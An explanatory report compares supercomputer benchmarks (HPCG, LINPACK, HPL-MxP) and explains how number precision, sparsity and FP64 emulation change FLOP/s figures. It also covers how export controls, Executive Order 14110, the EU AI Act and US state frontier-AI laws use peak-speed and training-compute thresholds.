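The TOP500 now publishes a second benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), which depends much more on memory than LINPACK does. It also solves linear equations, but nearly all the coefficients are zero. The equations represent a three-dimensional grid in which each point affects only itself and its immediate neighbors, so an equation has at most 27 nonzero coefficients, however many unknowns there are. Many simulations of heat, fluids and structures produce equations of this kind.

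HPCG solves the equations by repeatedly improving a guess rather than by eliminating unknowns one by one. Each round calculates how far the guess is from satisfying the equations and uses the error to find a better guess. This requires multiplying the matrix by a column of numbers. For every nonzero coefficient, the processor performs one multiplication and one addition, and must fetch the 8-byte coefficient and usually another 4 bytes that give its position. The intensity of this step is therefore at most about 1/6 FLOP per byte, roughly a hundredth of the figure for multiplying 200 × 200 blocks.

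TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists the June scores beside those from HPL. The last column follows from the other two.

| Machine | HPL (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
| Alps | 435 | 3.67 | 0.8% |
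| CHIE-4 | 135 | 3.76 | 2.8% |

Fugaku and Alps are almost level on HPL, but Fugaku is more than four times as fast on HPCG. Fugaku's processors have unusually fast memory for their arithmetic speed. CHIE-4, at the Japanese company SoftBank, has less than a third of the HPL score of Alps but narrowly beats it on HPCG. LINPACK predicts HPCG quite well for LineShine, El Capitan and Frontier, which come in the same order on both benchmarks, with nearly the same ratio between their scores.

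HPCG is a better predictor than LINPACK for only some programs. AFES ran at 74% of the Earth Simulator's LINPACK speed, and HPCG, on which most machines reach about 1%, would have predicted its speed poorly. Many scientific programs have arithmetic intensities between those of HPCG and HPL.

### Why LINPACK remains useful

Kerbyson and colleagues write that comparisons based on peak speed or LINPACK alone are "at best misleading". Their alternative method needed detailed knowledge of two programs and several assumptions about a machine they could not test. They estimated that matching the Earth Simulator would take an ASCI Q of between 12 and 125 teraflop/s, depending on the program and how well it used the processors. Such a study can help a laboratory choose a machine for its own work, but nobody could repeat it for 500 machines twice a year.

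Operators can run LINPACK on nearly any large machine. The type of problem and the number of credited operations are fixed, and the program checks its answer. An application such as SAGE has none of these advantages, because it exists in many versions and each may suit a different machine. Even the HPCG results have large gaps. By June 2026, for example, no result had been submitted for JUPITER Booster in Germany, which ranked fifth on the TOP500.

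The consistent method also allows comparisons between machines decades apart. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a Chinese news report on the November 2026 list, gives the last-place machine's score as 2.857 petaflop/s, about 80 times the Earth Simulator's score.

### Machines missing from the list

Entry to the TOP500 is voluntary, and many of the largest AI clusters have never appeared on it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. A LINPACK run takes time on an expensive machine that could be training a model or serving customers. Companies can get publicity from a blog post instead, and many prefer not to tell competitors the number and size of their machines. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is the only machine in the top ten that belongs to a large American cloud company.

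Pilz and colleagues built their dataset with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI. They compared machines by the advertised peak speed of their chips on 16-bit numbers. In March 2025, El Capitan led the TOP500 but by that measure had 22% of the peak speed of Colossus, the AI company xAI's cluster of 200,000 chips. Companies owned about 80% of the computing capacity in the dataset, up from 40% in 2019. The dataset covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the researchers think they missed more company machines than government ones.

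Coverage has improved since then. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The largest is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By contrast, 翁 reports that the combined LINPACK score of all 500 machines on the TOP500 rose by only 4.4% in the six months to November 2026, to 19.57 exaflop/s. Only 27 machines were new, the fewest in the list's history, and the organizers said growth had moved to "AI factories".

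Eagle contains 14,400 NVIDIA H100 chips and scored 561 petaflop/s, or about 39 teraflop/s per chip. At that rate, roughly 500,000 H100s would equal the combined score of the whole list. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google holds the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. Google's chips would probably score much less than ten times the list's total on LINPACK, though, because Epoch AI's conversion uses the short number formats common in AI, and many AI chips are much slower in FP64, the format LINPACK uses.

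LineShine drew 42 megawatts during its LINPACK run, according to TOP500. By comparison, Epoch AI puts the total capacity of 99 AI data center sites at 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling, an average of about 206 megawatts each.

Pilz and colleagues write that Chinese machines are missing from TOP500 because their owners stopped submitting results in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. The Chinese system LineShine took first place in June 2026, but TOP500 notes that no other big Chinese system has joined it. Experts told Reuters, in an article carried by The Express Tribune (2026), that first place did not make LineShine the world's fastest computer for AI, partly because of how the organizers compile the list.

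Epoch AI's figures cover many of the missing machines, but they are less certain than LINPACK scores. The group estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and other records, and most of these clusters have no results from a common benchmark.

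## How do number precision and sparsity change a FLOP/s figure?

NVIDIA's H100, the chip in Microsoft's Eagle, has official peak speeds ranging from 34 to 3,958 teraflop/s. Each peak applies to one number format and one set of arithmetic units, and the highest ones assume that half the entries in a matrix are zeros. Comparing two chips therefore requires knowing the precision of each figure and whether it assumes sparsity.

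### One chip, many peaks

The table compares the H100 with the B300, a later NVIDIA chip for AI data centers. The H100 figures come from NVIDIA's product page. NVIDIA lists the B300's speeds for a server with eight of the chips, so the table shows one-eighth of each figure. "Dense" means the chip performs every operation, and "sparse" means it skips half of them.

| Peak speed in teraflop/s | H100, dense | H100, sparse | B300, dense | B300, sparse |
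|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary units | 34 | – | 1.25 | – |
| FP64, tensor cores | 67 | – | 1.25 | – |
| BF16, tensor cores | 989 | 1,979 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| FP8, tensor cores | 1,979 | 3,958 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| FP4, tensor cores | – | – | 13,500 | 18,000 |

Tensor cores are units that multiply small blocks of matrices in a single instruction. They double the H100's FP64 peak, but only for matrix multiplication.

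The B300 is more than twice as fast as the H100 in FP8 but about 54 times slower than the H100's tensor cores in FP64, because NVIDIA gave most of the B300's arithmetic circuits to the short formats that AI uses. The low FP64 speed makes the B300 a poor choice for running LINPACK but hardly affects language model training.

The H100 page lists only the sparse figures for BF16 and FP8. The dense figures are half as large, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page. Some numbers are therefore ambiguous. For example, 1,979 teraflop/s is both the H100's sparse peak in BF16 and its dense peak in FP8. Halving the sparse figure doesn't work for every chip, since the B300's sparse FP4 peak is only a third higher than its dense one.

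Eagle has 14,400 H100s, so these figures give it a peak of between 0.49 and 57 exaflop/s. TOP500 lists its peak as 0.847 exaflop/s, or about 59 teraflop/s per H100. That is lower than the tensor-core figure of 67, probably because the TOP500 figure is based on a slower clock than the one on the product page.

### Why narrower numbers run faster

A circuit that multiplies two numbers combines every significant bit of one with every significant bit of the other. FP64 has 53 significant bits, so multiplying two FP64 numbers takes 53 × 53 = 2,809 combinations. BF16 has 8 and needs 64, while the E4M3 version of FP8 has 4 and needs 16. A designer can fit many more low-precision multipliers into the same area of silicon.

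FP64 multiplication needs 44 times as many bit combinations as BF16, but the H100's BF16 peak is only 15 times its FP64 peak. A floating-point unit also has to line up exponents and add each product to a running sum, which tensor cores usually keep in a wider format.

Shorter numbers also take less time to move. AMD's *Low precision floating point types*, a guide for programmers, lists lower memory and bandwidth needs among the benefits of FP16 and FP8. On the H100, going from 16-bit numbers (BF16) to 8-bit numbers (FP8) almost exactly doubles the speed, from 989 to 1,979 teraflop/s, so speed multiplied by bit length is about 15,800 in both cases. Some export rules multiply speed by bit length for this reason.

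Even so, arithmetic has sped up more than memory, so a program needs a higher arithmetic intensity to approach peak speed in a short format. The H100 can move 3.35 terabytes per second to or from memory. If it fetched 200 × 200 blocks from memory, multiplied them and wrote back the product, memory would limit it to 83% of its tensor-core peak in FP64 but only 23% of its dense peak in FP8. To get closer to the FP8 peak, programmers have to use larger blocks or keep more of the data on the chip.

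Until about a decade ago, most floating-point computation used 32-bit or 64-bit formats. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) attributes the spread of narrower formats to deep learning, which has come to dominate computation. Pilz and colleagues found that AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and partly to 8-bit, between 2019 and 2025.

FP4 is an extreme case, because the version in NVIDIA's chips can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Software therefore gives each small group of numbers a shared scaling factor, which lets the whole group be very large or very small.

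Changing the number format changes how long training takes but not the total FLOP. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 173 days to perform 10^25 FLOP in FP64, 12 days in BF16 and 6 days in FP8.

### Structured sparsity

Multiplying by zero gives zero, so a chip can skip those multiplications if it can locate the zeros. Finding scattered zeros usually takes longer than multiplying by them. NVIDIA's tensor cores therefore support a fixed pattern called 2:4 structured sparsity, in which each group of four neighboring entries in one of the two matrices being multiplied must contain at least two zeros.

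Suppose a group of four parameters is 0, 3, 0, −2, and the chip has to multiply them by the inputs 5, 1, 4, 2 and add up the products:

(0 × 5) + (3 × 1) + (0 × 4) + (−2 × 2) = −1

The chip stores only 3 and −2, with a short code for their positions. It uses the code to pick out the matching inputs, 1 and 2, and performs two multiplications and two additions. The dense calculation would take four of each, counting the addition to the running sum. The sparse peak figure includes all eight operations, although the chip performs only four.

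An H100's sparse FP8 peak of 3,958 teraflop/s includes operations that the chip skips, and it never performs more than 1,979 trillion operations per second. TOP500 banned Strassen's method to close a similar loophole, that of counting operations that a program avoided. By contrast, HPCG, the benchmark that relies on memory, counts only the operations on nonzero coefficients in its sparse matrices.

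The doubled figure still describes a real gain if a model's matrices fit the pattern. Developers can train a model with dense matrices, set the two smallest parameters in each group of four to zero, and train a little longer to recover the lost accuracy. The finished model runs faster, but rarely twice as fast, because other parts of the work don't speed up.

Large training runs normally use dense arithmetic. The parameters keep changing, so the best two to keep in each group of four may change as well. Another difficulty is that the backward pass uses the parameter matrices with their rows and columns exchanged, and a matrix with two zeros in every four entries along its rows may not have them down its columns. Researchers have found patterns that work in both directions, but these leave less freedom to choose which parameters to drop. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their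 parameters for each token, are sparse in a different sense and don't need this hardware feature.

Pilz and colleagues left sparse peaks out of their dataset of AI supercomputers and added up only the dense ones. The choice of peak greatly affects how efficiently a training run appears to have used its chips. The developers' estimate for the 70-billion-parameter model on Alps implies an average of about 212 teraflop/s per GPU. Those GPUs are H100s packaged with a CPU, so the run would reach 21% of the dense BF16 peak or 11% of the sparse one.

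### How HPL-MxP works

The TOP500 organizers also publish results for HPL-MxP, a benchmark that, like LINPACK, involves solving a dense system of linear equations. Supercomputers can do most of the work in short, much less precise number formats, but the final answer must be as accurate as one from a 64-bit calculation.

The equation 3x = 1 illustrates the method. A rough calculation gives 0.33 for 1/3, so the first guess is x = 0.33. An accurate multiplication gives 3 × 0.33 = 0.99, which is 0.01 too small. Multiplying this error by the rough value of 1/3 gives a correction of 0.01 × 0.33 = 0.0033, and the guess becomes 0.3333. Another round gives 0.333333. Each round adds two correct digits, even though the only division was accurate to just two digits.

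In HPL-MxP, the rough value of 1/3 becomes a low-precision LU factorization of a huge matrix. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, describe the procedure:

1. The program generates the matrix A and the right-hand side b. It makes the entries on A's diagonal large enough that elimination works without partial pivoting.
2. If necessary, it rescales the numbers to fit the range of the short format. The time for this counts.
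3. It factorizes A into L and U in low precision. For example, it can process each group of columns in FP32 and update the rest of the matrix by multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding the products in 32 bits.
4. It uses L and U to calculate a first guess at the solution.
5. It calculates the remaining error in FP64 and uses L and U to find a correction. It repeats this until the solution is accurate enough. The recommended method, GMRES, combines the corrections from all the rounds so far to make the error as small as possible.
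6. It checks the solution with a formula much like HPL's. The run is invalid if the error is too large or the refinement took more than 50 rounds.

The score uses the same operation count as HPL, written here with a more exact n² term:

HPL-MxP score = (2/3 n³ + 3/2 n²) / total time in seconds

The time includes the refinement, but the formula adds no operations for it. Each round takes about 4n² operations, so with a million equations, 50 rounds would add only 0.03% to the count. The rounds can take a larger share of the time because they run in FP64, depend on memory speed and make processors wait for one another.

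Dongarra and Luszczek write that the results "are not the traditional flop/s", because operations at different stages use different number formats. The score is the speed the machine would have needed to solve the same problem in the same time using ordinary elimination. It can therefore exceed the machine's FP64 peak, which no valid HPL score should do.

The choice of matrix also makes the problem easier than HPL's. The *Rules* for HPL-AI, the benchmark's former name, set each diagonal entry to the sum of the absolute values of the others in its row. With a million random entries between −1 and 1, that would be about 500,000, far beyond the FP16 limit of 65,504, so the program would have to rescale the matrix. For official runs, Dongarra and Luszczek advise against diagonal entries that grow in proportion to n, partly because the solution becomes too predictable. Their analysis suggests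 making them grow with the square root of n instead.

### Scores on HPL and HPL-MxP

The table uses the June 2026 results from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The HPL-MxP score for SoftBank's CHIE-4 comes from TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025) and is consistent with the speedup on the June 2026 list.

| Machine | FP64 peak (exaflop/s) | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (credited exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP relative to HPL |
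|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 2.821 | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 times |
| Aurora | 1.980 | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 times |
| Frontier | 2.056 | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 times |
| LineShine | 2.736 | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 times |
| CHIE-4 | – | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 times |

LineShine, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora kept the top four places, in that order, on the main TOP500 list in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). On HPL-MxP, LineShine ranks fourth, and El Capitan is more than twice as fast as LineShine.

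LineShine has no GPUs (James, 2026, *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*). A vector unit that processes eight 64-bit numbers at once can typically process thirty-two 16-bit numbers, a fourfold gain. LineShine's speedup of 3.6 times would fit that. Tensor cores and similar units in GPUs offer a much larger gain.

CHIE-4 has 6% of LineShine's HPL score but 42% of its HPL-MxP score. Both scores are accurate, but HPL-MxP is the better guide to dense 16-bit matrix multiplication, and so to much of AI training. It doesn't show whether a machine can supply its chips with data and coordinate them throughout a training run.

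Glenn Lockwood, who publishes notes on supercomputing, calls HPL-MxP "problematic" because it rewards low precision above all else. The factorization takes nearly all the time on large runs, so switching it from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the score, even though the machine solves the same problem to the same accuracy. A high score could come from a fast machine or from one with an unusually large gap between its low-precision and FP64 speeds. HPL-MxP also omits partial pivoting, which reduces communication, so not all of the speedup over HPL comes from lower precision.

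HPL-AI's older rules mention 16-bit arithmetic only as an example. Lockwood reports that operators began submitting FP8 results around the November 2025 supercomputing conference, and that the organizers then set FP16 as the minimum. The order of events is not entirely clear, since Dongarra and Luszczek had already described FP16 as the minimum that September. The benchmark now limits precision for the same reason HPL does, which is that operators could otherwise raise their scores by changing the number format.

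### Emulating FP64

HPL-MxP uses low precision for a rough answer and then corrects it. The Ozaki scheme, named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, uses low-precision units to calculate an accurate matrix product directly. It splits each long number into short pieces, much as people do in long multiplication. To find 1,234 × 5,678 with a calculator that accepts only two-digit numbers, one could split the factors into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78:

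12 × 56 = 672, worth 6,720,000

12 × 78 + 34 × 56 = 2,840, worth 284,000

34 × 78 = 2,652

The total is 7,006,652, which is exactly right. It took four small multiplications to replace one large one.

For matrices, the program first scales the numbers in each row or column to a common exponent. It then cuts every number into slices of about seven bits, so that each matrix becomes a sum of matrices with short entries. Tensor cores multiply these matrices in INT8, a format for 8-bit integers, and add the products in 32 bits. A sum of 1,000 such products fits into 32 bits without rounding. FP64 has 53 significant bits, so each number needs eight slices. Multiplying each slice of one matrix by each slice of the other gives 64 matrix products. The program can skip those too small to affect the result, which leaves 36.

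A newer version, Ozaki II, needs fewer products because it works with remainders instead of slices. For example, a computer can find 12 × 17 from remainders after division by 5, 7 and 9:

| | Divided by 5 | Divided by 7 | Divided by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 12 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Remainder of 17 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Remainder of their product | 4 | 1 | 6 |

The only number from 0 to 314 with remainders 4, 1 and 6 is 204, which is the right answer. Each divisor needs only one small multiplication. For FP64 matrices of 1,000 rows and columns, the exact results can be about 117 bits long, and 15 suitable divisors of up to eight bits cover that range. The program therefore needs 15 INT8 matrix products instead of 36.

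Researchers have adapted the idea to floating-point formats because some new AI chips have much less INT8 capacity than the H100. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) uses FP8 tensor cores with the original scheme, and *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) does the same with Ozaki II. In *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, Hoefler (2026) searched for the schemes that need the fewest small matrix products in each format. On three recent NVIDIA chips, the INT8, FP8 and FP4 versions all ran faster than the chips' own FP64 arithmetic, up to 83 times faster on the B300.

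Much of that factor comes from how slow the B300 is in FP64. Eighty-three times its peak of 1.25 teraflop/s is about 104 teraflop/s, or 1.5 times the H100's tensor-core peak. Dongarra and Luszczek had noted that integer emulation is worthwhile only on chips with very little FP64 hardware.

NVIDIA's next chip, Rubin, has a hardware FP64 peak of 33 teraflop/s, and the company also quotes 200 teraflop/s for emulated FP64 matrix multiplication. In TechBriefly (2026), NVIDIA's Ernst says the result is "still FP64", while AMD's Malaya warns that small errors in physical simulations can grow until the calculation fails. An emulated product can be as accurate as an ordinary FP64 one if it uses enough slices or divisors, so Malaya's warning applies mainly to programs that use too few, or whose numbers vary too widely in size.

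There is more disagreement about how many programs would benefit, including between NVIDIA and AMD, which sell competing chips. NVIDIA (2026) says that many simulations in fields such as chemistry and materials science spend most of their time on dense FP64 matrix multiplication. AMD, whose chip has more FP64 hardware, says that Ozaki schemes suit less than 10% of supercomputer workloads and triple memory use, according to Kampman's *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (2026). Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN computing center in Kobe, favors emulation for certain workloads in ServerNews' *FP64 — это не Святой Грааль* ("FP64 is not the Holy Grail", 2026).

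In the roofline model, Rubin's memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second would limit it to 3.7 teraflop/s on the main step of HPCG, which performs about 1/6 FLOP per byte. Its FP64 hardware is already fast enough for that. Programs that mostly multiply matrices can use emulation. Programs are likely to suffer if they perform more than about 1.5 FLOP per byte but don't consist of matrix multiplication, because they need fast FP64 hardware and the Ozaki scheme can't replace it.

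### Counting emulated operations

An FP64 product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes about 2 billion FLOP by the usual count. Ozaki II with 15 divisors gets the same result with about 30 billion small operations, plus some work to split the numbers and put them back together. In INT8, those are integer operations, so a strict count of floating-point operations would include almost none of them. Depending on the convention, the same matrix product could count as 2 billion FLOP, nearly zero, or, if it used an FP8 version, tens of billions.

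NVIDIA's figure of 200 teraflop/s for Rubin uses the first convention, counting the FP64 operations that the emulation replaces. This count is useful for estimating how soon a chemistry simulation will finish, but it is a poor measure of how many operations the circuits perform. The speed applies only to matrix multiplication.

TOP500 also credits operations by formula, but its 2026 rules ban integer emulation, including the INT8 versions of the Ozaki scheme. Neither that ban nor the one on low precision followed by refinement describes emulation in FP8 or FP4, which are floating-point formats. However, the rules also require about 2/3 n³ operations in 64-bit arithmetic, which on a plain reading excludes FP8 emulation because it multiplies in 8 bits. In both 2025 and 2026, the organizers reported mixed-precision results under HPL-MxP and kept them out of the main ranking.

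The exclusion will matter more as chips like Rubin become more common. At the quoted emulation speed, about 11,000 Rubin chips would equal LineShine's LINPACK score. If the chips used only their FP64 hardware, it would take about 67,000 of them, even if every chip ran at its peak.

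## Which legal limits rest on peak speed, and which on total training compute?

The law uses peak speed mainly in export controls, which decide which chips and computers a company needs a license to sell abroad. A 2023 US executive order also set a speed threshold for computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The laws in the European Union, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea that single out AI models use the total number of operations in training instead.

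### Composite theoretical performance

The United States and its allies limited computer exports during the Cold War because fast machines help with designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. From the early 1990s they rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. An exporter started with the rate R at which each processor could do arithmetic, on integers or floating-point numbers, and adjusted it for the length of the numbers:

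theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + bits/96)

The factor in parentheses is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. The exporter then added up the processors, counting the fastest in full and the others only in part. If the processors did not share memory, the second counted for at most 75% of its speed and those after the 256th for at most 30%. CTP therefore partly accounted for the difficulty of getting many processors to work together.

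Ordinary products soon overtook the limits. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, exceeded 2,000 Mtops, the level at which some sales to certain countries needed a license, and Apple advertised it as a weapon. By 2002 the government had raised that level to 190,000 Mtops. Congress's auditors had concluded that the controls were ineffective, partly because a buyer could link many small computers, each below the limit. The formula was also complicated and did little to separate supercomputers from large collections of ordinary chips.

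### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP):

APP = the sum, over all processors, of weight × peak FP64 speed

Only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more count, so a processor that cannot handle such numbers scores zero. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector processor must have at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers, each of which stores a row of 64 or more numbers. The unit is the weighted teraflop, or WT.

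The Earth Simulator's processors worked on rows of up to 256 numbers. At the vector weight, the whole machine has an APP of:

40.96 teraflop/s × 0.9 = 36.9 WT

The Earth Simulator overtook ASCI White, an American machine with ordinary processors and a listed peak of 12.288 teraflop/s, which gives an APP of 3.7 WT. The Earth Simulator was five times as fast on LINPACK, but its APP is ten times as high. The weights are based on a judgment about processor types, not on tests of either machine. Vector machines tended to reach a larger share of their peak on scientific programs, but the comparison with ASCI Q showed that this advantage depended heavily on the program.

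APP also drops CTP's discount for large numbers of processors. It leaves out the speed of the network, as the TOP500's peak figure does.

The first limit under the new formula was 0.75 WT, which 14 of the Earth Simulator's 640 nodes would together have exceeded. Regulators later raised it in steps to 70 WT, nearly twice the rating of the whole machine.

### Total processing performance

Because APP counts only 64-bit arithmetic, it is a poor measure of AI chips. An H100 has a 64-bit peak of 67 teraflop/s but rates about 20 WT, because NVIDIA's GPUs process numbers in groups of 32, too few for the vector weight. The newer B300 is more than twice as fast in the formats AI uses, yet it rates only about 0.4 WT. A buyer could put more than 180 of them in one computer without reaching 70 WT.

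In October 2022 the Bureau introduced a separate control for chips, based on speed multiplied by bit length. The limit was 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. NVIDIA responded with versions for China that had slower connections and nearly the same arithmetic speed. A year later the Bureau dropped the connection test and named the product total processing performance (TPP):

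TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × bits per number

The factor of 2 counts each step as a multiplication and an addition, so the first two terms together are the chip's usual peak in trillions of operations per second. The steps can use integers or floating-point numbers. The exporter uses the format that gives the highest result, with the dense peak rather than the sparse one. For an H100, the calculation gives:

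BF16: 989 × 16 = 15,824

FP8: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The small difference comes from rounding in NVIDIA's figures. Under CTP's adjustment for bit length, the FP8 speed would have rated two-thirds higher than the BF16 speed. Under TPP, a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a shorter format, as long as halving the bits only doubles the speed. The B300's speed more than doubles from FP8 to FP4. Its TPP is 36,000 in BF16 and FP8 but 54,000 in FP4, so FP4 determines its rating.

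The table applies both formulas to four cases. TPP is a measure for chips, so its values for the two complete machines are only for comparison.

| | FP64 peak (teraflop/s) | APP (WT) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI White, whole machine | 12.29 | 3.7 | 786 |
| Earth Simulator, whole machine | 40.96 | 36.9 | 2,621 |
| One H100 | 67 | 20 | 15,832 |
| One B300 | 1.25 | 0.4 | 54,000 |

By APP, the Earth Simulator outranks an H100. By TPP, it has about a sixth of an H100's rating.

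Manufacturers could get around a limit on each chip by selling smaller chips in larger numbers. The 2023 rule therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip falls under the strictest control if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters and a density of about 19, so it meets either test. A lower tier covers some chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a lower density.

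TPP can also be added up across chips. A January 2025 rule would have set quotas, measured in TPP, for many countries. Shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to one buyer, or about 1,700 H100s, would not have counted toward the quota. The rule would also have controlled exports of the parameters of some models trained with at least 10^26 operations, so it combined a speed threshold with a training-compute threshold. In May 2025, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

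In January 2026 the Bureau changed its policy on licenses for China. It had generally presumed that it would refuse them for the most powerful chips, but it now reviews applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H100 meets both conditions, and a B300 fails the first. Peak speed doesn't account for memory bandwidth, which can limit a chip's actual speed, as the roofline model shows. TPP has not replaced APP, which still applies to complete computers.

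### The cluster limit in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report large computing clusters to the government. It covered machines in a single data center, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 "integer or floating-point operations per second" for training AI. This limit was a peak speed, so a company could check whether a cluster reached it by multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed on the chip's data sheet.

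The order did not say which figure to use. For the H100, the choice changes the answer by a factor of four even among formats that AI developers use:

| Peak used | Per H100 (teraflop/s) | H100s needed for 10^20 per second |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, tensor cores | 67 | 1.5 million |
| BF16, dense | 989 | 101,000 |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 51,000 |
| FP8, sparse | 3,958 | 25,000 |

A company with 60,000 H100s could have called itself exempt based on BF16 speed or covered based on FP8 speed. The words "for training AI" count against using the FP64 figure, and probably against using the sparse one, because large training runs normally use dense arithmetic. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a detailed reporting rule that specified speeds "without sparsity" but left open the choice between BF16 and FP8. The Bureau never completed the rule. Multiplying speed by bit length,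 as TPP does, would have avoided most of the ambiguity.

The order also required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster at the speed limit, running at its peak, would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

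President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, ending both thresholds, but American states adopted the figure of 10^26. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, traces the high thresholds in state bills to the order. None of the three state laws described below includes the cluster limit.

### The European threshold and the 2026 amendments

Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act sets a threshold on total training compute for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A model passes the threshold if its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, which the article calls the "cumulative amount of computation". The law then presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, which would place it in the class of models "with systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks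 of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption of systemic risk, so it mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks despite the amount of compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the European Commission's text of the article.

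Article 3(67) of the Act defines floating-point operations to include assignments as well as mathematical operations. An assignment stores a value under a name, as in "let x equal 3.5". Numerical analysts leave assignments out of their operation counts. Under a literal reading of the definition, storing a floating-point result would count as an operation, so two programs that performed the same arithmetic could have different totals. The Commission's 2025 guidelines offer more practical ways to count.

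The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 without changing either provision. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes the definition of a safety component in Article 3 and adds two definitions of company sizes, but it does not change point 67. It amends no articles between 50 and 56, so Article 51 also stays the same. The EU published the amendments on July 24 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, and they took effect three days later. The law firm Steptoe notes that they postpone rules for high-risk AI systems but not the obligations for general-purpose models. The Commission's consolidated text of Article 51, which includes the amendments, still has the 10^25 threshold.

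The amendments restate the procedure for changing the threshold. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend it when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The Commission can do this by delegated act, a kind of regulation that does not need a new law. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either body can also extend that period by three months or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. The power runs for five years from August 1, 2024, and renews automatically unless one of them opposes it.

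### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate "frontier models" with nearly identical definitions. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

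All three laws also have a revenue test for developers. A "large frontier developer" is one whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In California, a developer that crosses the compute threshold must publish basic information about a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must summarize their risk assessments.

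New York's original definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 "computational operations" at a compute cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the cost test, a model could have fallen outside the law because chips became cheaper. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version with California's definition on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

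The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and contacts, and share the cost of the office that administers the law.

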